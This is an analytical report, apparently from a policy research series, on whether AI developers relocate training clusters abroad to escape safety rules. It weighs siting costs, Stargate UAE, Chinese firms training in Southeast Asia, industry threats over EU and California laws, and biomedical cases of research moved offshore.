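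How soon a cluster can start running matters far more than the price of its electricity. A cluster that draws one gigawatt continuously uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so power that is two cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves roughly $175 million a year. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's one gigawatt at $37.9 billion, or about $7.6 billion a year if the site lasts five years. Leaving the equipment idle for a month would cost about $630 million, more than three years of savings on electricity.

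Developers' spending fits this arithmetic. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a working cluster in Tennessee from xAI, a competitor. The deal covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

Capital explains the Gulf's appeal better than cheap power does. Emirati and Saudi funds have used sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings. According to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that wants such an investor has a reason to build in the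 investor's country.

But a developer can take Gulf money and build in Texas, since the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers. Money may not be the tightest constraint, either. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

Chips are easier to get for a cluster in the United States, because sending them to the Gulf requires an export license. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements suggest that G42 and Oracle can acquire about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE. At Epoch AI's rates for converting chips to power, 100,000 GB300s would be just enough to fill the first 200 megawatts. The projected full cluster would need eight years' worth of chips at that pace, although each newer chip does more work. G42's approval from November 2025 covers about a third of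 the chips the first two buildings could hold.

### Permits, neighbors, taxes and staff

Regulation is among the reasons given for building abroad, but the rules in question govern land and energy, not what a model can do. Transformer's 2024 article opened with the claim that "burdensome regulations" were pushing AI companies overseas. Its examples were that regulators had blocked an Amazon plan to draw more power from a nuclear plant, and that Meta had reportedly abandoned a site because of a rare species of bee.

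Local opposition has since become a larger problem. American voters decided 53 ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and favored limits in 52 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count that Bragg cites. Brookings reports that some counties have moratoriums on new data centers, bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support, and some governors have turned to new taxes on the energy data centers use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site under way, and opposition to another OpenAI site in Michigan.

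A statewide moratorium could push a developer to build elsewhere much more directly than a reporting duty could, because it makes building in the state impossible. But the nearest place across the border is usually another state. Texas increased its operating data center capacity by 71% in a year, about twice the world average growth rate, according to Synergy Research Group. Local constraints also limit building in other countries, and have caused Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore to fall in Synergy's ranking.

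Congress may make it easier to build domestically. On November 19 the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and sent it to the House, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026).

Tax incentives are available both in the United States and in other countries. Brookings mentions substantial subsidies abroad, and *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) lists long-standing fiscal incentives among the reasons for the dense clusters in Virginia, Texas, Ohio and North Carolina. The Associated Press found that companies have begun promising to take fewer public handouts in the United States, or to pay communities more, in return for permission to build.

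Staff matter least in deciding where to build a cluster, because researchers can run it remotely. The labor shortage Brookings mentions is of skilled construction workers.

### Do safety rules appear on any list?

John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, gives the fullest list of siting factors: nearby customers, the cost and availability of land and power, networks, ease of doing business, financial incentives, political stability and natural hazards. He adds that power and local objections have become more important with AI. Brookings has a similar list, with more on security and Gulf capital, and neither list includes AI safety rules.

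Two items are broad enough that they might include safety rules. "Ease of doing business" could cover any kind of law. Brookings also counts "permissive siting regulation" among the Gulf's attractions, though that phrase plainly refers to permission to build. Transformer comes closest to the subject when it notes that a host country gains influence over safety regulation, but it presents this as a consequence of building abroad and a concern for Washington, and does not suggest that companies want it.

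Company filings tend to describe needs in the same practical terms. Microsoft wrote in its annual report for fiscal year 2023 that its data centers depend on land with permits, predictable energy, networking supplies and servers.

### Stargate UAE

The Abu Dhabi project is the best-documented example of a frontier developer's cluster abroad. G42's subsidiary Khazna constructs the buildings. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips as well and that OpenAI will use them. That would make OpenAI closer to a tenant than an owner, as it usually is. The Straits Times reports that the one-gigawatt cluster costs $30 billion, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate.

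The announced size is far ahead of what exists:

- Planned for the whole campus: 5 gigawatts.
- Planned for Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's median estimate for completion is January 2028.
- Built: 200 megawatts. Khazna announced on December 8 that it had finished the first two buildings, as Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus*.
- In service: the two buildings were only then entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

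The partners mostly talk about using AI and selling it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that it was making progress on the country's "infrastructure and adoption priorities". Neither mentioned training a frontier model there, nor did Oracle's chairman.

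OpenAI and G42 could switch the cluster from serving users to training frontier models without putting up another building, as long as the network between the chips is fast enough. If the first 200 megawatts hold about 100,000 GB300s, and those chips run at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, they would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in the US state laws in about 12 days. A training run as large as Grok 4's would take about two months.

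OpenAI has little need to train models abroad at present. Its Abilene site already draws four times as much power as the first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, and it has a 1,750-megawatt site under construction in New Mexico. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, all of Stargate UAE would add about a twelfth of that amount.

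The US government's position has affected OpenAI's plan to build in the UAE more than any safety law has. Transformer reported in 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed building there but turned to American sites after US officials objected. In May 2025 the new Trump administration welcomed the plan, and the president attended its unveiling. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not become law until four months later.

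### The strikes of March 2026

Building in the Gulf became riskier after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. On March 1 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the strikes caused structural damage and power cuts, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

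Stargate UAE was a named target, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site, which is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Emirati officials have since considered missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how much these measures would add to the cost or how long they would take. Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

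A training cluster is in some ways more vulnerable to attack than an ordinary cloud region. A cloud company can move customers' work to another site, but a training run uses thousands of chips working together in one place. The developer can save copies of the weights elsewhere, so an attack would not necessarily destroy the model, but the developer would still need another cluster as large to finish the run.

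The partners nevertheless kept building. In December, Khazna mentioned preparations for the next phase, so the war has changed the project's design but not ended it. A company that mainly wanted to avoid a reporting duty would be unlikely to pay for missile defense unless the site's other attractions already justified the expense.

### The threatened tax

On November 20, 2026, President Trump told reporters that American companies could build data centers in other countries, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He argued that China would otherwise take the data centers, and said he would not allow one proposed in Finland, according to Mollman (2026), *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

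Trump gave no rate or starting date for the tax and said he had not yet told his own officials about it. Only Congress can impose a federal tax, as Bragg points out, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it to. He could make foreign sites more expensive without Congress, for example by having BIS refuse export licenses. But his administration had been helping companies build abroad. It had negotiated the Abu Dhabi project, and in the same week as the threat, BIS published the rule exempting American companies from its new license requirement in five countries.

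Trump's tax threat unsettled the market before its meaning was clear. Three days later, MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described it as a new policy risk for $153 billion of projects in the Gulf. Work in Abu Dhabi continued, and Khazna made its announcement less than three weeks after the threat.

A tax on American companies that build abroad might not apply to Stargate UAE, since an Emirati company is building it and probably owns the chips. The San Francisco firm could likewise rent a cluster that another company had built. To cover such arrangements, Congress would have to tax the use of foreign computing, which would also affect companies that serve foreign customers from nearby data centers. Safety laws pose a similar drafting problem with subsidiaries.

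### What the silence about safety rules can show

If a firm doesn't mention safety rules when explaining its choice of site, that is only weak evidence that the rules didn't influence it. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that they did, and believes a firm with this motive would hide it four times out of five. If the firm then talks only about electricity and investors, the observer should lower the estimate to about 17%.

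Published lists of siting factors are also poor evidence of whether developers choose sites to avoid safety rules. Synergy studies 21 companies that build data centers for everything from online shopping to games, while frontier safety laws concern only a handful of developers. Such laws could matter greatly to two of those companies and still not appear in a list of general factors.

The dates are more informative. A large site takes up to two years to build, so companies chose most of those now operating before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The partners in Stargate UAE announced it before the governor signed the law. They could have expected regulation, since California's legislature had passed a frontier AI bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. But they could not have known what a later law would require or whether it would apply to training abroad.

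North America's share of proposed data center power fell in early 2026. The timing is consistent with an effect of SB 53, but the destination does not fit well, because part of the gain went to a region that includes the European Union, which has stricter rules on models. Uptime Intelligence attributes the increase to more announcements of gigawatt campuses, and its figures cover large data centers of every kind.

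OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but their largest known clusters are in Texas and Indiana, respectively. If California regulated only training done in the state, both companies would already be outside the rule without building abroad. Moving training overseas would give them a further way to avoid regulation only if a federal rule applied just to training on US territory, and no general federal safety rule for frontier training exists.

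Firms have therefore had almost nothing to gain so far by moving a cluster abroad to avoid safety rules, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would do if Congress adopted a strict rule that applied only to training in the United States. Internal documents comparing two sites would be better evidence, as would a firm's decision to accept power that cost more or took longer to get just to avoid a rule.

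## Have AI firms moved, or threatened to move, to escape rules?

Chinese companies have trained AI models in Southeast Asia because US export rules kept the best chips out of China. This is the clearest case of rules causing training to move, but those rules were foreign and did not concern safety. American developers have sometimes warned that regulation would drive them or their staff away, but no large one appears to have moved its training or headquarters because of a safety law.

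### Chinese models in Southeast Asian data centers

Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, train their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025). People with direct knowledge said that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

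The companies usually lease capacity from non-Chinese operators. This has let them avoid the license that companies with a Chinese parent have needed to buy advanced chips since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). One operator in Singapore called the arrangement "all legally compliant".

The known deals vary greatly in size. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It also cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese technology giant Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, INF Tech's chips would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, and Tencent's about three months. INF Tech's cluster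 is therefore better suited to training smaller models or fine-tuning existing ones, while Tencent's could handle a frontier run if the company used it for training.

Chinese industry insiders call the practice "train abroad, infer at home", according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Inference, or answering users' questions, needs less powerful chips than training does, so companies can do more of it in China.

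DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trains its models in China, The Irish Times reports. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans. It also works closely with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, so the stockpile may not be the only reason it trains there. Still, the contrast suggests that the others went abroad for chips, not for cheaper power or more lenient regulators.

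### How the United States responded

In July 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed to Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, that it was formally investigating Chinese firms' access to American chips.

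Even if Kratsios was right about Thailand, Moonshot had not necessarily broken the law. Wallstreetcn notes that renting computing power abroad was mostly legal, except for companies that were on US blacklists or hid who controlled them. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with these chips, which would be more serious because a Chinese company needs a license to acquire them.

The BIS rule of November 2026 closed much of the gap by requiring a license for chips in data centers that supply significant computing to Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose of undermining these companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). INF Tech's cluster was about seven times the rule's size threshold. Data centers that already serve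 such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

Chinese companies had expected restrictions. Days before BIS issued the rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some were asking operators to reserve capacity for them. According to Tan, many existing contracts run for five to seven years, so the 90-day deadline could disrupt them.

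The rule does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, because BIS regulates exports and transfers abroad. Tan warned in May that Chinese companies might rent chips there, which was also legal, if Washington restricted only foreign data centers. The Remote Access Security Act, which was awaiting Senate action in mid-November, would let BIS regulate rentals in both places. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided American sites because US agencies can watch them more easily there.

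### Which rules the Chinese companies escaped

The case meets the strict definition of regulatory arbitrage, because the companies would probably have trained at home if they could have bought the chips there. It also shows that a developer can direct large training runs from another country and still produce very good models. The companies moved quickly because they rented existing data centers instead of building their own.

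Chinese companies that train models abroad are still subject to China's AI rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so a chatbot trained in Malaysia needs the same Chinese security assessment and registration as one trained in Beijing. Chinese companies also may not move private data out of the country. The Irish Times reports that when a client wants a model customized with such data, that training has to stay in China.

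Moonshot AI may be one exception. Beijing has pressed companies to use Chinese chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If that is true, Moonshot escaped a domestic rule, though that rule protects China's chip industry rather than public safety.

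The San Francisco firm has much less reason to move than a Chinese developer had. According to Tom's Hardware's source, a Chinese developer that stayed home had to use chips a generation or two behind Nvidia's and faced waits of several months. The San Francisco firm can buy the best chips at home, and if it trained abroad, it would still have to file the same reports with California.

### OpenAI's warning to Europe

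In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He objected to drafts that might have classed systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from the EU, not moving OpenAI's training. The Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever they are trained, so training elsewhere would not have helped OpenAI. OpenAI then expanded in Europe. It announced a Dublin office in September 2023, made its Irish company responsible for European users in early 2024 and signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025.

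Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, arguing that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves under the draft AI Act. The final Act set separate requirements for such models, much as OpenAI wanted, though other companies and several governments had also pushed for changes.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. That month Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San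 Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty.

Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so relocating would not exempt them. He added that the technology industry had wrongly made the same prediction about California's privacy law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as "theater" and a negotiating tactic.

Wiener's reply is convincing about companies, but Kwon was writing about people, whom the reply addresses less fully. An engineer might leave California because an employer hires elsewhere, even if the employer still has to follow California law. But the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to expensive modifications of them, so most start-ups would have had no direct obligations to avoid by moving.

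Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly on the grounds that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. He also mentioned in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He may have been thinking about them leaving, but he did not give that as his reason. OpenAI later leased another large building in San Francisco, which weakens the warning somewhat, although it signed the lease knowing that the bill had failed.

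### The laws that passed

No large developer appears to have publicly threatened to leave over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or an agreement with the federal testing center. In New York, critics predicted that companies would withhold their best models from the state. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, replied in June 2025 that companies had no economic reason to do so.

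OpenAI came closest to moving in a dispute over charity law. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. The company denied that it planned to leave. In October, Attorney General Rob Bonta allowed the restructuring on conditions that he said included a commitment to stay in California. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. California sued about a year later over the attack on Hugging Face.

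### Products kept out of Europe

Companies have been much more willing to withhold products than to move. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected, and restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. Google delayed launching its Bard chatbot in the EU that summer while it answered questions from the Irish regulator. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed EU competition law.

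Meta has kept restrictions in the EU for longer. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, calling the regulatory environment there unpredictable. The license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied rights to companies based in the EU, though EU residents could use products that others had built with it.

These disputes concerned privacy and competition law more than AI safety, but Meta's shows that a rule can affect training without driving it abroad. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused a plan to start training its models on Europeans' public posts. Using a foreign cluster would not have helped, because EU privacy law protects people in Europe wherever a company processes their data. Meta changed its notices and the procedure for objecting to the use of posts, and began training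 on them in May 2025.

### Refusing, lobbying and endorsing

Meta also refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither company left Europe, and the Act still applies to both.

Lobbying costs far less than moving. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund, Leading the Future, to support candidates who favor lighter and more uniform AI rules. It had more than $100 million, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Stargate UAE. The fund soon chose its first target, Bores, who was running for Congress. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. If Congress agreed, developers would get relief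 without relocating.

Some developers have supported the laws instead. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favor of the RAISE Act when the governor signed it, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The companies already published safety plans, so the laws required little new of them. Endorsing a law can also help a company shape the text and show Congress what national standard the company would accept. An endorsement is good evidence that the company does not consider that law worth leaving over, but weak evidence about how it would respond to stricter ones.

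### What moved, and what stayed

Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, reportedly because of US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials reviewed the sale under their export and investment rules, and in April 2026 they ordered the companies to undo it. The move therefore did not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach. However, Manus builds on other companies' models, so its case is weak evidence about where frontier developers might train theirs.

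| What moved | Case | Rule involved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Alibaba, ByteDance and others, to Southeast Asia | US chip export controls | BIS required licenses in November 2026 |
| Company | Manus, to Singapore | Reportedly US investment limits | China ordered its sale to Meta undone |
| Product | ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy law | Returned after about four weeks |
| Product | Apple's AI features in the EU | Competition law | Reached iPhones in spring 2025 |
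| Product | Meta's multimodal models in the EU | Mostly privacy law | License still excluded EU companies in April 2025 |
| Nothing | OpenAI's warning to Europe | Draft AI Act | OpenAI expanded there |
| Nothing | Warnings over SB 1047 | State safety bill | Newsom vetoed it |
| Nothing | OpenAI's reported talks about leaving California | Charity law | OpenAI promised to stay |
| Nothing | Meta's refusal to sign the Code | AI Act | Meta stayed in the market |

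No case in the table involves a developer moving its training to escape a safety law, but the sample is very small. Five large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) operate under two frontier safety laws now in force, the AI Act and SB 53, which makes ten chances to leave. If these were independent and the true probability of leaving were as high as 26% each time, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no departures. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests because the ten are not independent: the companies watch one another, and the two laws ask for similar things. It may also be too early to see a move, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and a new cluster can take two years to build.

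No company that threatened to leave has yet had to choose between leaving and accepting the rule it objected to. The EU dropped the classification that Altman opposed, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring.

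## What happened when risky research moved abroad?

Doctors and biologists have a longer record of moving to escape safety rules than AI developers, who have hardly any. American rules clearly drove the work abroad in two of the five cases below, a herpes vaccine trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts and a fertility treatment completed in Mexico. A few stem cell scientists also left after the United States limited federal funding for their field. In the other two cases, virus research in Wuhan and drug trials abroad, the choice of location had more to do with where the viruses and patients were than with the rules.

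### Virus research in Wuhan

In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study how bat coronaviruses might come to infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to partners in China. According to *Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026), about $600,000 went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology and $200,000 to Wuhan University over five years, together roughly a fifth of the grant.

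In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 American universities telling them to stop. The pause applied to federal money wherever the recipient spent it, so researchers could not have avoided it by sending the experiments to China.

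NIH examined the EcoHealth grant in 2016 and decided that the pause did not cover it. In 2018 it decided that the review system that had replaced the pause did not cover the grant either. It still required EcoHealth to report certain unexpected results immediately.

That requirement worked badly, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the health department's internal watchdog. EcoHealth submitted its report on the fifth year of research in August 2021, almost two years late, and NIH had not asked for it until that July. NIH then concluded that the report contained a result EcoHealth should have disclosed immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had described the same experiment in the previous year's report, but NIH could not confirm this. The auditors found that NIH had never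 clearly defined "immediate notification".

In November 2021 NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory records. EcoHealth had a contractual right to examine them, but the institute did not hand them over. The institute had cooperated for years before the COVID-19 outbreak, and EcoHealth had met its staff in person at least 20 times. But NIH supervised only EcoHealth and had no direct relationship with the institute, so it had little recourse when the cooperation ended. The San Francisco firm could face the same problem in Abu Dhabi, because a contractual right to the data center's records is useful only as long as the operator and its government are willing to honor it.

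NIH had trouble supervising other foreign recipients too. Another audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, found that NIH had not received about three-quarters of the audit reports due from foreign grant recipients.

People disagree about whether anyone used Wuhan to evade the pause. NIH said it worked in China because the bats that carry the closest known relatives of the SARS virus live in the south of the country. The dates support this explanation, because NIH approved the grant five months before the pause, as PolitiFact's *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research* points out. An American aid program had also supported work with the Wuhan institute through EcoHealth for several years before that.

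Critics argue that after the pause began, NIH officials used their discretion over definitions to keep funding work that should have stopped, according to Reason's *Is Donald Trump To Blame for a COVID Lab Leak?*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) includes an allegation that NIH's infectious disease institute paid for dangerous gain-of-function research in Wuhan and that this work is widely seen as the source of the pandemic. NIH denies that the grant paid for such research and told the auditors it did not believe the experiments in question were associated with the pandemic. Scientists and intelligence agencies have long disagreed about where the virus came from.

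Even if the critics are right about the definitions, officials could have interpreted the pause just as narrowly for a domestic laboratory. The stronger claim, that someone chose Wuhan to avoid the pause, conflicts with the dates. The case is better evidence that research abroad is hard to supervise than that researchers move it there to avoid rules.

The US government first punished the organizations involved. The health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding in September 2023 (HHS memo, 2025). In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president for five years (House Oversight Committee, *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*, 2025).

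The White House then changed the rule through an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and to make grant recipients certify that they do not take part in or fund such research abroad. A recipient that breaks these terms can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years, even if someone else pays for the foreign project.

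The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* went further in July 2026 and banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organizations would take a new statute. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a condition on research grants would hardly affect them, though a condition on federal contracts might.

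### Drug trials abroad

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and approval from an ethics board. It can run the trial abroad without FDA clearance, but the trial must meet FDA standards if the company wants to use the results to sell the drug in the United States. Since 2008 these standards have included independent ethics review, informed consent and the FDA's ability to check the data, by inspecting the site if necessary. The company must also show that the results are valid, complete and relevant to American patients, an FDA official explained in Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*.

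Drug companies use foreign trials heavily. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) examined the applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. PharmaTimes' *FDA inspecting fewer than 1% of foreign trial sites, OIG report finds* reported that 80% of these included data from foreign trials, and the Associated Press (2010) reported that 8% had no American data.

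The FDA inspected only 45 of the foreign sites, or 0.7%, in 20 of the 72 countries involved, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Inspecting Few Overseas Sites* (2010). The Rheumatologist puts the figure for American sites at 1.9%. Inspections were therefore rare in both places, but a foreign site was only a little over a third as likely to get one as an American site.

Most drug companies do not seem to have run trials abroad to escape the rules. Western Europe, which regulates drug trials strictly, had nearly 60% of the foreign sites and participants, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*. When companies needed many participants, they tended to choose Central and South America, where an average site enrolled about 130 people, compared with fewer than 40 in Western Europe. Faster recruitment explains that choice well, although weaker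 supervision may also have made some countries more attractive.

The best-known scandal also began with a shortage of patients at home. In 1996, during a huge meningitis epidemic in Nigeria, Pfizer tested its antibiotic Trovan on about 100 children in Kano and gave another 100 an established drug. Eleven of the 200 children died, five of them on Trovan, and others were left with lasting disabilities. Families accused Pfizer of failing to get informed consent and of giving the comparison group too low a dose. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said that Trovan had saved lives. Meningitis itself kills and disables children, so the deaths and disabilities alone don't show whether the trial harmed them.

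Pfizer could not have found that many patients in the United States so quickly, so the epidemic is enough to explain why it went to Kano. But the trial also shows how little a distant regulator protects participants. Pfizer had a letter showing ethics approval from the Kano hospital, but a Nigerian doctor later said that his office had written it after the trial and backdated it. FDA inspectors found discrepancies in the records, and Pfizer withdrew its request to market Trovan for epidemic meningitis. The FDA's standards kept Pfizer from benefiting from the data, but by then the children had already taken the risks.

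American courts were slow to help the families. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009), a federal appeals court let them sue in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that allows foreigners to bring certain claims under international law. Pfizer settled with Kano's state government that year for $75 million and with the families in 2011. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the Supreme Court largely ruled out such suits by applying to the statute the presumption that federal law doesn't cover conduct abroad.

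The EU's AI Act also relies on controlling market access, so it can have the same weakness. A regulator can refuse the finished model, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm during training.

### A herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts

In 2016 William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, tested his own herpes vaccine on St Kitts. He had co-founded the company Rational Vaccines to develop it. Most of the 20 participants were Americans who flew to the island several times for injections, and neither the FDA nor an ethics board monitored the trial, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*.

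The island had no special virus or group of patients. Halford, his company and most of the participants were American, so avoiding the FDA is by far the most likely reason he went there. According to Bloom's *Rational Vaccines Continues to Battle Herpes, This Time According to the Playbook*, Halford was also in a hurry because he knew he was dying of cancer. Reporters later found that he had already injected people in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013, without approval. Since he was evidently willing to break the rules at home too, a stricter law on foreign trials might not have stopped him.

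According to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*, Halford could have asked an ethics board in the host country to review the trial but did not. The government of St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had sought its permission either.

His university shared in the vaccine's patent but denied responsibility for the trial. The SIU School of Medicine (2018) said that Rational Vaccines had run the trial and that the school learned of it in October 2016, after it had ended. Caribbean News Service reported that the university also told the health department that it understood the company to be responsible for getting any government approval.

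Participants who had side effects could not get advice from the FDA, because it had not monitored the trial. They also had little independent information about what was in the vaccine or where Halford had made it, according to KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest for Herpes Cure Launched Rogue Trial*. Halford died in June 2017. Three participants sued in Illinois in March 2018, claiming that the company had broken US and international law (Offord, in *Recipients of Experimental Herpes Vaccine File Lawsuit*). The FDA reportedly opened a criminal investigation that spring.

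Investors linked to Peter Thiel put $7 million into the research after the offshore trial. But Rational Vaccines hoped to sell a vaccine in the United States, and KFF Health News noted that it was unclear how the company could win FDA approval with a trial the agency had not overseen. By 2020, Bloom writes, the company was developing its vaccines through the normal process. Holding the trial in St Kitts let Halford inject people sooner, but it did little to bring his company closer to selling a vaccine in the United States.

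### A birth after mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mitochondrial replacement combines the mother's main genetic material with a donor's healthy mitochondria so that she does not pass on a mitochondrial disease. The child has DNA from three people.

John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. The mother gave birth to a boy in April 2016. That September, Zhang told New Scientist he had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules".

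The rule he avoided was the FDA's requirement, since 2001, that clinics apply for permission before using such techniques on patients. The FDA had not authorized a trial of this one. In December 2015, Congress barred the agency from considering applications to create embryos with heritable genetic changes, but the mother was already pregnant by then, so the ban cannot have caused the move.

Zhang had gone abroad before. In 2003, after the FDA stepped in, he and his colleagues tried a related technique in Guangzhou, China. The pregnancy failed, and China soon prohibited the procedure. Britain legalized mitochondrial replacement in 2015 but required a license for each patient, and its regulator approved none until 2018. Zhang could have waited for a country to supervise the treatment, but by then the couple might have lost their chance of a healthy child.

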